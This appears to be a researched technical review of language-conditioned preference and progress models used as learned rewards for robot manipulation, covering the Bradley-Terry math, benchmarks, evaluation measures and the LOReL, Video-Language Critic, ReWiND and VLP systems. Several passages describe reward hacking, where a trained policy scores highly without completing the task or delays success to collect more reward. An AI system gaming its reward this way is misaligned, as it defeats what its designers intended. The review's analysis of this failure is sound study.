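# Language-conditioned preference models as reward functions: generalisation to unseen tasks and instructions

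## What a language-conditioned preference model is and how its generalisation is measured

A language-conditioned preference model takes a written task description and two recordings of behaviour, and predicts which recording shows the task done better. Most work on such models concerns robot manipulation, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons or putting a bowl on a plate. A robot that learns by practice needs a numerical signal that separates better attempts from worse ones, and engineers have traditionally written that signal by hand for each task. A language-conditioned preference model could supply the signal for many tasks, perhaps including tasks and phrasings absent from its training data. Whether a model generalises in this way depends on what changes between training and use, and on how generalisation is measured.

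### Rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent (here, software controlling a robot arm) observes a state, such as joint positions or a camera image, and chooses an action. Its rule for choosing is its policy, π. A reward function R(s, a) returns a number for each state and action. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of language-conditioned manipulation, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

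J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The reward function is the only part of this objective that specifies what the designer wants. If it rewards the wrong behaviour, a good learning algorithm will find a policy that performs that behaviour well.

Rewards for robot tasks take work to write. The pick-and-place reward in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) combines separate terms for reaching the object, grasping it and bringing it to the goal. Rewarding only final success is simpler, but an untrained arm may never succeed by accident and so never receive any reward. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) add in *VLP* that accurate rewards require expert knowledge, and that an agent may collect a high return without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

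Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written reward with comparisons. A person or a program looks at two trajectories (recordings of single attempts, as video frames or as states and actions) and marks the better one. Often the comparison covers only segments of the two. A model then learns scores that agree with the marks, and these scores serve as the reward. Comparisons suit failed attempts particularly well. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that progress is easy to score in a successful demonstration but ill-defined in a failure, where it may rise and fall. It is usually still clear that the failure was worse than the demonstration.

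In its classical form, the method handles one task. Annotators judge with a single goal in mind, and the fitted model has no input that states the goal, so a second task requires a second round of comparisons. Adding a task description as an input removes that restriction, because the model can then score the same video of a closing drawer high under "close the drawer" and low under "open the drawer". A goal image could play a similar role, but Yao and colleagues consider language a more compact and editable way to express relations, constraints and corrections.

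### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from an assumption that each item i has a hidden positive strength pᵢ, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score turns this into a formula with unbounded scores. For two videos v₁ and v₂ under an instruction l, and a model that gives each video a score f(v|l), the probability of preferring v₁ is

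P(v₁ ≻ v₂ | l) = exp f(v₁|l) / [exp f(v₁|l) + exp f(v₂|l)] = σ( f(v₁|l) − f(v₂|l) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer", v₁ shows the drawer fully open at the end and scores 1.2, and v₂ shows it half open and scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer v₁ about 73% of the time.

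Training adjusts f to make the recorded labels probable. With y = 0 when the label favours v₁, y = 1 when it favours v₂ and y = 0.5 for a tie, the cross-entropy loss for one pair is

L = −(1 − y) log P(v₁ ≻ v₂ | l) − y log P(v₂ ≻ v₁ | l)

In the example, a label favouring v₁ gives a loss of −log 0.73, or about 0.31. A label favouring v₂ gives a loss of about 1.31, and gradient descent would then move the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. The loss for a tie label is lowest when the scores are equal.

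A large score gap need not mean that one option is much better than the other. If judges disagree with one another, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches their rate of disagreement. Many robot experiments instead use scripted labels, which a program computes from the simulator's own reward function and which are always the same for a given pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. The final gap therefore depends on when training stops and on what else limits the network.

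In the older formulation, a model assigns a reward to every step and f is the sum of those rewards over the segment, whereas VLP's f is a single score for the whole video. Getting a reward at every step from a whole-video model requires scoring the video up to frame 1, then up to frame 2, and so on.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Take any quantity c(l) that depends on the instruction but not on the video, and define a second model f′(v|l) = f(v|l) + c(l). For two videos under the same instruction,

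f′(v₁|l) − f′(v₂|l) = f(v₁|l) + c(l) − f(v₂|l) − c(l) = f(v₁|l) − f(v₂|l)

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so the two models predict identical preferences and have identical losses on any dataset whose comparisons each use a single instruction. Collecting more such comparisons cannot distinguish the models, even if the paired videos come from different tasks. If one video shows a drawer and the other a window, and the model scores both under the drawer instruction, c(l) still cancels.

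The following illustration uses three phrasings of one task, with the scores from the earlier example and arbitrary constants for the two rewordings.

| Instruction | Constant | Drawer fully open | Drawer half open | Preference for fully open | Videos scoring above 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "open the drawer" | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | fully open only |
| "pull the drawer open" | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0.73 | neither |
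| "slide the drawer out" | +1.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.73 | both |

The model ranks the videos correctly under all three phrasings, but a rule that declares success when the score passes 1.0 works only under the original. A test of rewordings that checks only which video scores higher can therefore give a perfect result even when the scores themselves shift enough to break such a rule.

This is a known property of reward models for text, where the prompt takes the place of the instruction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it as a proposition. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that taking the minimum or median over several reward models is meaningless if each model has a different constant. To address this, the paper adds a loss term proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair, which pulls each pair's midpoint towards zero. The level then depends on which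 pairs are in the dataset. An instruction whose training pairs are mostly bad failures would get about the same midpoint as one whose pairs are mostly near-successes, so the same threshold would still correspond to different levels of performance under the two. Labels on single trajectories, such as success or a progress value, fix the level directly.

In practice c(l) will not be arbitrary, because one network handles all instructions and will probably give similar levels to two phrasings with similar text encodings. The comparison loss does not guarantee this, so it needs to be measured for each network.

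Adding a constant to every step's reward can affect more than thresholds. If an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, a large positive constant lets the robot collect more total reward by taking 200 steps than by finishing in 50. A single policy that learns many instructions together also receives rewards at different levels for reasons unrelated to its performance. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence that mismatched rewards hurt learning. They trained multi-task algorithms on the same ten tasks with two sets of hand-written rewards. Only the newer set keeps returns within a similar range across tasks. One algorithm, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time with the older set and 73.6% with the newer one. The two sets also differ in design, so scale may not explain the whole gap, though McLean and colleagues think it is the likely reason.

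### Two uses of the model

The trained model can score the robot's behaviour directly, and the learning algorithm then uses the score as reward. Robometer works this way, although the reward comes from its progress estimates and the comparisons serve as additional training. The model can instead compare pairs of trajectories from the target task, as in VLP, and a separate reward model or policy for that task learns from the resulting labels.

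Labelling requires less of the preference model because only the order within a pair matters, and all pairs for a task can share one instruction, so c(l) cancels. A researcher can also inspect the labels before any robot learns from them. However, each new task requires another round of training, and the per-task model can fail even if every label is correct.

Using a preference model's scores directly as the reward avoids the need for a second reward model, but it trains the policy to maximise those scores. A model that ranks recordings well enough can still be a poor reward for this purpose. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, selecting the best of several candidate trajectories requires only that their order be right, whereas a policy trained on the reward will find behaviour that scores highly without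 accomplishing the task.

### What can change between training and use

"Generalises" covers at least five different changes, and success with one says little about the others.

The task can be new, meaning that the training data contain no trajectories for it. Some new tasks differ more from the training tasks than others. Yu and colleagues distinguish parametric variation, such as reaching for a puck at different positions, from non-parametric variation, such as reaching for a puck versus opening a window. Only non-parametric variation gives a new task in any interesting sense, and even then the training data may contain similar tasks. They note that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look nearly identical for some object positions.

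A new wording may describe a task that the model has met in training or one that it has not. These cases are worth separating because, with a familiar task, the model might recognise the scene and barely use the words. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in robot policies. It perturbed simulated tasks along seven dimensions, including camera viewpoint, lighting, object layout and the wording of the instruction. The policies were largely insensitive to rewording, and further experiments indicated that this was because they tended to ignore the instruction altogether. The experiments did not test reward models, but the same problem can arise there. Stable scores under a paraphrase are therefore a good sign only if the scores also change when the instruction names a different task.

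The scene and viewpoint can change while the task and instruction stay the same. Fei and colleagues report that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and that changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced it most. Newer policies do much better. *E0.5* (2026) reaches 88.8% success on the 10,030 perturbed tasks without extra training, but its success rate is lower when the starting position (83.7%) or viewpoint (84.4%) changes than when the lighting does (98.5%). A reward model that takes video as input also has to handle changes in viewpoint.

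The body performing the task can change, from one robot arm to another or from a human hand to a gripper. This changes how every frame looks and often how the task is done.

The change that is hardest to notice is in behaviour. A model may learn from clean demonstrations and random actions, then have to score a half-trained policy whose behaviour resembles neither. Robometer (Liang et al.) lists exploration, small execution errors that compound, and noisy data collection as sources of such trajectories. This shift arises even when the task, wording, scene and robot are all familiar, and it continues throughout training because the policy keeps changing.

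*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which behaviours supplied the pairs, so even unlimited data would not determine a single correct f. People who care about speed in some comparisons and gentleness in others could easily produce such preferences. The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues takes a similar practical view, that the scores are meaningful only for ordering items like those in the training comparisons.

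### The simulators

Most tests take place in simulation, where researchers can repeat a task thousands of times and compute labels for free.

Meta-World, by Yu and colleagues, contains 50 tabletop tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm, including opening a door, inserting a peg and pressing a button. Object and goal positions vary within each task. Its ML45 split has 45 tasks for training and 5 for testing. Yu and colleagues chose training tasks that were structurally similar to the test tasks so that transfer would be possible, which makes success on the split limited evidence of generalisation to dissimilar tasks. They also let a learning agent practise a little on each test task, whereas a preference model without task-specific examples has to score the test tasks without practice. With only five test tasks, even ten thousand test pairs give only five independent observations of what happens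 on a new task.

McLean and colleagues document that Meta-World's original reward functions were at some point overwritten by a new set with a different design. In the pick-and-place task, the older per-step reward peaks at around 1,200 and the newer one at 10. A scripted label that favours the trajectory with the larger summed reward can therefore depend on the software version, and so can a model's accuracy against such labels.

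ManiSkill2 (Gu, Xiang et al., 2023) has 20 task families and more than 2,000 object models. Tasks in a family share an objective but differ in objects and starting states, and the evaluation includes objects absent from training. It covers a wider range than Meta-World, including mobile and two-armed robots and soft materials such as clay and water. Its peg-insertion task, modelled on Meta-World's, counts as a success only if half the peg goes in, whereas earlier versions required only that the peg's head approach the surface of the hole. Moving from Meta-World to ManiSkill2 can therefore change the scene, the physics and the success criterion at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

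*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to separate some of these changes. It has 130 tasks, each with an instruction in words. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but two identical bowls stand in different places and the instruction determines which one to take. LIBERO-Object changes the object, and LIBERO-Goal changes the goal while keeping the objects and layout fixed. The other 100 tasks mix these changes and are divided into 90 short tasks (LIBERO-90) and 10 long ones (LIBERO-Long). In the paper's experiments, policies did no better with encodings of the full task descriptions than with encodings of bare task identifiers, which fits the warning about ignored instructions.

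### The measures

Preference accuracy is the share of trajectory pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. Random guessing scores 50% when there are no ties. Accuracy matches the training objective and is the natural measure when the model is used for labelling, but its difficulty depends on the pairs. If every pair compares a smooth expert demonstration with random arm movements, a model could score close to 100% by detecting smoothness, without using the instruction. Pairs from the same task at similar quality are harder, as are pairs of competent trajectories where only one follows the instruction. Accuracy also does not depend on the size of score gaps or, by the argument above, on c(l).

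Value order correlation (VOC) measures how well a model's frame-by-frame scores for a single successful trajectory agree with the order of the frames, from −1 to 1. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test progress estimates on dozens of robot datasets without training a policy for each. A progress model estimates how far a task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1, and its estimate should rise over an expert demonstration. Ma and colleagues use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which also depends on how closely the scores follow a straight line over time. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 over four evenly spaced frames give a rank correlation of 1.0 but a Pearson correlation of about 0.875, so VOC figures from the two papers are not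 interchangeable.

VOC's weakness is that a model can score well by tracking time alone. Ma and colleagues found that vision-language models (VLMs), which are pretrained on images or video together with text, tended to output steadily rising values when given frames in their natural order, whatever the task description or the quality of the attempt. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames before asking for estimates. Liang, Lin and colleagues later demonstrated the weakness with a control that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time. It gets a VOC of 1.000, higher than any real model in their comparison.

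Kendall's tau measures how well a model ranks whole trajectories of graded quality. In the tau-a form that both Liang papers use, it is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. For example, one failed, one partly successful and one fully successful attempt at the same task make three pairs. Final scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively, order all three pairs correctly and give a tau of 1. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 put the partial success above the full one, so two pairs are right, one is wrong, and tau is 1/3. If the failed and partial attempts tie at 0.2 and the full success gets 0.9, the tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong, and tau is 2/3.

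The elapsed-time control has a tau of 0, since every video ends at the same value and all pairs tie. Tau is therefore much better at detecting rewards that merely track elapsed time. Without ties, tau equals twice the preference accuracy minus one, so it has the same weaknesses as accuracy. Correctly ordered final scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 give a perfect tau but might be nearly useless as a reward when there is noise. Tau on final scores also doesn't show how the score changed during an attempt, such as whether it fell when the robot dropped the cup. And all the trajectories in a comparison share one correct instruction, so a model could do well without using the instruction.

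A matrix of videos against instructions tests whether a model uses language. It contains the score of a successful video of each of several tasks under every instruction, and the scores should be high on the diagonal, where video and instruction match. If a model ignores language, each video gets the same score under every instruction, so the diagonal does not stand out. If a model has learned only from comparisons and each column is an instruction, scores within a column can be compared to find the video that best fits that instruction, because the constant c(l) cancels. Comparing scores along a row to find the instruction that best fits a video is less reliable, because c(l) can differ between instructions and determine the result.

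Liang and colleagues summarise Robometer's matrix by the fraction of total reward that falls on matching pairs. This fraction changes if a constant is added to every score, even though no preference changes. If a column has 0.9 for the match and 0.1 for the mismatch, the match gets 90% of the reward, but adding 1 to both scores lowers that to 63%. The fraction is therefore reasonable for progress scores with a fixed zero but would mislead for pure preference scores. The matrix also contains only successes, usually of visibly different tasks, so a model may score matching pairs highest just by recognising an object such as a drawer. Detecting that the robot put the right cup on the wrong shelf is a different ability, which the matrix tests only if it includes such a case.

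Policy success is the share of attempts in which a robot trained with the reward completes the task. In Meta-World, that typically means the object ends within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm. Policy success is the outcome people want from a reward, and the only one of these measures that involves behaviour produced by a policy in training. It is also the hardest to interpret because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues note, the result depends on the starting policy, the exploration and the optimiser as well as on the reward model. A strong learner can succeed on an easy task despite a poor reward, and a perfect reward doesn't guarantee success if the learner is weak. Running the same learner with the simulator's own reward, and again with an uninformative one, would show how much the reward can affect success on that task. A distance test also measures only where the object ended up,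 so it counts an attempt as a success even if the robot knocked over other objects along the way.

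## Earlier rewards learned from described videos: LOReL, Video-Language Critic and ReWiND

A reward model that takes an instruction as input doesn't have to be trained on comparisons between better and worse attempts. LOReL (2021), Video-Language Critic (2024) and ReWiND (2025) learn from recordings that come with a written description of what the robot did. Their labels are easy to produce because they need little beyond the description and the order of the frames. Preference labels are worth collecting if a model can learn something from them that it can't learn from these simpler labels, so it helps to know how well the three systems generalised to new tasks and wordings.

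### Start and end states: LOReL

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduced Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning (LOReL), a method designed to use robot recordings of any quality, including random movements. People watch each recording and write a command that describes it, so a failed attempt to pick up a marker can become a successful example of "reach to the marker".

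The reward is a classifier R(s₀, s, l). It takes the first image s₀, the current image s and the instruction l, and outputs the probability that the change from s₀ to s completes the instruction. Training maximises

E[ log R(s₀, s_T, l) ] + E[ log(1 − R(s₀′, s_T′, l′)) ]

The first term covers recordings paired with their own descriptions, where s_T is the last image. The second covers two kinds of negative examples. Instruction negatives pair the images from one recording with the description of another. Flipped negatives swap the first and last images, so a drawer going from open to closed counts as a failure to open it. Every label is an absolute yes or no, which fixes the level of the score for each instruction.

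Some instruction negatives are wrong because the sampling rule treats any two differently worded descriptions as different tasks. In the real-robot data, "open the left drawer" appears 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times, and an episode from either group can serve as a negative for the other. Nair and colleagues found that the reward worked despite this noise, but these negatives train the classifier to distinguish descriptions that mean the same thing, when it needs to treat them alike to handle reworded instructions.

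LOReL plans with this reward instead of training a policy on it. A second model learns to predict the images that a sequence of actions would produce. In simulation, the planner samples 200 sequences of 20 actions, scores each predicted final image with the classifier, and samples again around the best 10%. After three rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence.

The simulated test used a Meta-World-based scene with a robot arm, a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. Nair and colleagues recorded 50,000 episodes of random actions, and a program generated descriptions such as "turn the faucet right" from the changes in object positions. They then evaluated six tasks, all present in this data, first with the original commands and then with new wordings. Nine volunteers supplied the most natural of the new wordings, such as "Twirl valve right" and "Unclose the cabinet". The table gives success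 rates.

| Wording of the command | Pretrained language encoder | Same architecture trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' wording | 46% | 21% |

The pretrained encoder is distilBERT, a small language model whose weights stay fixed during training. Between the original commands and the volunteers' wordings, success fell by 10 points with the encoder and by 19 without it. This is probably because distilBERT already gives "rotate tap" and "turn faucet" similar encodings, a similarity the reward model could not have learned from the programmatic descriptions. But the encoder also added 16 points on the original commands, so part of its benefit is unrelated to rewording.

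This is good evidence that unseen instructions can work for seen tasks, but only in a narrow setting. Several of the volunteers' wordings hardly differ from the templates ("Turn the faucet to the left"), and with six tasks in one fixed scene, a word like "drawer" or "left" is mostly enough to identify the task. In addition, the figures measure the planner's success, so they show the effect of rewording on the reward only indirectly.

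On a real Franka arm at a desk, LOReL succeeded in 66% of trials across five tasks, with ten trials each. It learned from recordings made in a separate project that had trained policies by trial and error at the same desk. Crowd workers wrote 6,000 descriptions of these recordings. Nair and colleagues also tested two longer commands. "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully" succeeded 7 times out of 10, compared with 9 for the short version. For moving the stapler, the long and short commands each succeeded 5 times out of 10.

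Removing instruction negatives from training cut success in simulation from 56% to 27%. Removing flipped negatives barely changed success in simulation (55%) but cut it from 66% to 36% on the real robot. All of the drop on the real robot came from the three tasks that move an object. Success at moving the stapler fell from 50% to zero, while success at reaching for a marker stayed at 70%. Nair and colleagues think that with only 1,600 usable real episodes, the classifier trained without flipped negatives overfits to which objects are in view.

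LOReL's reward depends only on the first and last images of an attempt, so it can't represent an instruction such as "close the drawer slowly". Two attempts that share those images get the same score, however the robot behaved in between.

### Matching videos to captions: Video-Language Critic

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, score the whole video. Their network starts from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions. It encodes 12 frames and the instruction, and a transformer combines them into one score S(v, l). Training uses batches of N videos with their captions. One part of the loss asks each caption's own video to outscore the others:

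L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp S(vᵢ, lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(vⱼ, lᵢ) ]

With two videos, the loss for the first caption becomes −log σ( S(v₁, l₁) − S(v₂, l₁) ), which is the Bradley-Terry loss used in preference models. But the labels record which video belongs to the caption, and usually not which attempt was better. A second term trains the model to score each video higher with its own caption than with the other captions. Because this term compares scores across instructions, an offset c(l) that depends only on the instruction doesn't cancel, and the model has to learn consistent score levels for different instructions.

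A further term, with weight α, penalises any fall in the score during a successful video:

(α/N) Σᵢ Σₜ max( 0, S(vᵢ up to frame t, lᵢ) − S(vᵢ up to frame t+1, lᵢ) )

If four frames score 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.1 before weighting, because the score falls once, from 0.4 to 0.3. The penalty is zero when scores rise steadily, but also when they stay flat, so this term can't train the model to reward success without caption matching.

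Alakuijala and colleagues recognised that a model can solve part of the caption matching by finding the objects named in the caption, so they chose their settings on 19 scenes from another simulator, VLMBench. In each scene, several attempts start identically but grasp different objects, and only one follows the instruction. Adding the ordering term raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4%, a difference of fewer than two scenes. Combining frames and text in one transformer had a larger effect, reaching 80.0% compared with 60.0% for the more common design, which encodes the video and text separately and compares the results.

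The Meta-World training set also includes failed attempts, which serve only as extra wrong videos for the captions. When a failed attempt shows the task in the caption, the model in effect learns to rank a success above a failure at that task. This is the closest Video-Language Critic comes to using quality labels.

In the policy tests, Alakuijala and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. The reward was the model's normalised score plus 50 times the simulator's success signal, so the experiments measure how much the model speeds up learning when the simulator already detects success. The team compared success rates after the amount of practice a policy needs to solve the task with Meta-World's hand-written reward.

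One experiment tested transfer from other robots by training the reward model on 698,000 described episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many real laboratories. Only 0.33% of the episodes show the Sawyer arm that Meta-World simulates. Over 25 tasks, policies reached 63% success when this model's reward was added to the success signal and 58% with the success signal alone (standard error 4 points for each). Nearly all of the gain came from the 13 harder tasks, where success rose from 62% to 72%. On tasks solved both with and without the added reward, it roughly halved the practice needed. Policies reached 78% with a model trained on Meta-World videos of all the tasks, so data from the target scene helped far more than a very large amount of data from elsewhere.

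To test it on unseen tasks, Video-Language Critic was trained on 40 Meta-World tasks, with ten held out by taking every fifth task in alphabetical order. This avoids choosing favourable tasks by hand, but it separates variants with similar names, such as door-open and door-lock, so the training set often includes a task closely related to a held-out one. Even policies trained with the hand-written reward fail on four of the ten. On the other six, policies reached a success rate of 72% with Video-Language Critic and 41% with the success signal alone.

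LOReL's training objective, used with the same modern network, reached 59%. The standard errors are 11 points for Video-Language Critic and 9 for LOReL, so there is fairly weak evidence that the newer objective is better on unseen tasks, and somewhat stronger evidence that either objective beats having no learned reward.

A planning test on the held-out tasks comes closer to measuring preference accuracy. The model scored six attempts, one correct and five in which the arm made the same kind of movement towards a random place. It gave the correct attempt the highest score 80% of the time, compared with 36% for LOReL's objective and about 17% for chance. Accuracy on individual tasks and steps ranged from 20%, which is close to chance, to 100%.

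### Progress and rewound video: ReWiND

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a reward that estimates progress directly. For a demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. For a video v′ of some other task, the target is zero throughout:

L = Σₜ ( R(v up to frame t, l) − t/T )² + Σₜ R(v′ up to frame t, l)²

Demonstrations contain no failures, so Zhang and colleagues make artificial ones by running part of a video backwards. With a ten-frame demonstration, for example, they might stop at frame 6 and go back three frames. The model then gets frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, with targets that rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall to 0.3. If frame 6 shows the gripper closing on a cup, the result looks something like a robot grasping the cup and then losing it. They apply this to 80% of the training videos.

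ReWiND gives a position code only to the first frame of a video. A transformer normally receives one for every frame, but a model could then estimate progress from the frame number alone. ReWiND also keeps its image and language encoders fixed, as LOReL did with distilBERT, and uses a language model to write extra wordings for each training instruction.

The Meta-World training set has 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, to which Zhang and colleagues add about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment. They test the reward on 17 other Meta-World tasks, which they chose because each shares some characteristic with a training task. For example, training includes opening a window, and the test includes closing one. A rewound window-opening video looks a lot like window-closing, so the model has trained on something close to the unseen motion, although only as an example of failing to open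 the window. Success on this split is therefore evidence of transfer only to related tasks.

The next table gives three rank correlations for the unseen tasks; 1 is best. The middle column shows how well the model orders failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, which came from policies at different stages of training. The last column repeats the correlation with time for four wordings of each instruction.

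| Model | Rewards against time in successful videos | Order of failed, near-successful and successful attempts | Rewards against time, four wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND without Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| ReWiND without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
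| ReWiND without extra wordings | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| ReWiND with every frame's position | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The model whose output correlated best with time was not the best at recognising failure. Giving the model every frame's position produced the best correlation but a worse ordering of attempts, as one would expect if the model partly counts frames. Removing the Meta-World demonstrations barely changed the correlation but nearly destroyed the ordering. Testing only on successful videos would therefore have led to choosing a worse reward. Rewinding improved the ordering, as Zhang and colleagues intended, raising its score from 0.56 to 0.82.

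Video-Language Critic scored −0.18 when Zhang and colleagues trained it on their 100 successful demonstrations. For their held-out test, Alakuijala and colleagues had used about 2,900 Meta-World videos, nearly half of them failures. ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment used the same 100 demonstrations and scored 0.76, so its design suits a small dataset without failures. We can't tell from this comparison which design is better when failures are available.

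The wording test is weak evidence that ReWiND uses language. It uses one successful video per task and checks whether rewards still rise when "close the door" becomes "shut the door". A reward that ignored the instruction and simply rose with time would pass perfectly. Better evidence comes from a matrix pairing videos with instructions for the unseen tasks, where ReWiND separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the other models did.

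ReWiND's rewards also helped policies learn. Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on the demonstrations, using rewards from the model, and then let it practise for 100,000 steps on each of eight unseen tasks. Success reached 79%, about twice the figure with Video-Language Critic, while practice with only a success signal achieved almost nothing. The 79% is an interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters of the results. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight tasks because the initial policy already behaved reasonably on them.

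On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of these tasks were familiar. The others changed the amount of clutter, the layout or the wording, which Zhang and colleagues all count as "unseen". For instance, "Put the orange cup on the red plate" is on their list of tasks with demonstrations, but the test moves the plate further away. The 68% therefore mixes several kinds of generalisation and is weak evidence of how well ReWiND handles tasks without training trajectories.

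In all these experiments, the policy also received a bonus when a person or the simulator reported success. In Meta-World the bonus was 200, more than the maximum total progress reward in a 128-step episode. Without the bonus, the policy could collect more reward by delaying success, because success ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues considered declaring success whenever estimated progress passed a threshold, but the range of the estimates varied too much between unseen tasks. Progress labels fix the level of the score on the training tasks, and that level did not transfer reliably to unseen ones. In Robohub's interview *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025), two of ReWiND's developers name removing the dependence on reported success as future work.

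More training data was not enough to make ReWiND's small network generalise either. When Liang and colleagues retrained the architecture on a million trajectories for their Robometer experiments, its Kendall's tau on new scenes was only 0.01.

### What each label can teach

Labelling each frame t/T assumes that later frames always show more progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, find this assumption throughout work that learns rewards from frame order. It is roughly true of a smooth demonstration but false whenever the robot slips and recovers. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that loses its grip while folding a garment and wrinkles it again, while the label keeps rising. They replaced each frame's label with the average label of similar frames from other recordings. By this estimate,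 progress was about to fall at 13.4% of frames.

Time labels also depend on the operator's speed. If one operator has a drawer half open at frame 50 of 100, the label is 0.5, but if another pauses first and reaches the same state at frame 140 of 200, the label is 0.7. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model may fit such differences using irrelevant details of appearance. Video-Language Critic's ordering term avoids this problem because it sets no target values, but it still penalises the model for lowering its score when the state of the cloth gets worse.

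Training on rewound video teaches a model that scores can fall. In their survey of 114 methods, Liang and colleagues object that when a robot really drops something, the motion runs forwards in time. In a rewound grasp, the gripper carries the cup back down, whereas a cup that slips falls on its own while the gripper keeps going. Some rewound videos are also physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues reply that a robot will never produce them. That seems right, but it doesn't address the failures that rewinding never produces, such as knocking the cup over.

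Instruction negatives teach a model which task a video shows, but they help less when the robot does almost the right thing. As the survey points out, putting an object in the wrong place changes one relation in the scene and keeps the instruction the same. ReWiND's zero targets also create a conflict when tasks begin alike. Putting an orange cup in a box and putting it on a plate both start with picking it up. Under the plate instruction, however, the box video's target is zero from the start, while the plate video's target rises. The model can't tell the openings apart, so the loss pulls its early estimates to a value between the two targets.

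Simulation can supply some of the missing failures. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) replays successful demonstrations with deliberate faults, including a gripper that never closes, an early release and a shifted goal. These failures run forwards in time, and the shifted goal provides the kind of near-miss that instruction negatives lack.

None of the three systems has a label that ranks one completed attempt above another. LOReL counts every described change as a success, and ReWiND's target at the end of every demonstration is 1. An attempt that opens a drawer cleanly would get the same target as one that knocks over a mug on the way. A comparison can record the difference if the judge cares about the mug, but a scripted label won't if the simulator's reward measures only the drawer.

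## VLP: training one preference model on many described tasks

Vision-Language Preference learning (VLP) trains one model on comparisons from 45 simulated tasks, then uses it to label pairs of attempts at other tasks. Unlike LOReL, Video-Language Critic and ReWiND, it uses explicit labels for which of two attempts at a task is better. Liu and colleagues generate these labels with a program instead of having people compare videos. The program follows fixed rules about what counts as better, some of which are questionable.

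### From video and instruction to a score

The model's inputs are an instruction and eight frames, evenly spaced over a video. Its output is a single score for the video, f(v|l).

VLP encodes its video and text inputs with CLIP, the image-caption model that Video-Language Critic also starts from. CLIP's image encoder divides each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and outputs a vector for each patch. Its text encoder outputs a vector for each word or part of a word. Both encoders stay frozen, so training changes only the layers Liu and colleagues add on top.

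Those layers form a transformer. Self-attention first combines information within each list, and cross-attention then combines information between the two lists. This lets the vector for "drawer" incorporate information mainly from the patches that show the drawer, and lets the vectors for those patches incorporate information from the words about it. The model averages the vectors in each list, joins the two averages and passes the result through a small network that outputs the score.

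Opening and closing a drawer can produce nearly the same frames in opposite orders. Attention followed by averaging gives the same result for any order of frames unless something marks each frame's position. Liu and colleagues don't describe any position marking, though the code they built on may include it. Without it, the model could tell opening from closing only by cues within individual frames, such as how the gripper touches the handle.

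The model scores each video separately because processing two videos together would take more computation. Scoring 200 videos takes 200 passes through the network, and comparing any of the 19,900 possible pairs then requires no further passes. Separate scores also rule out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training takes about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

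### Quality levels from scripted policies

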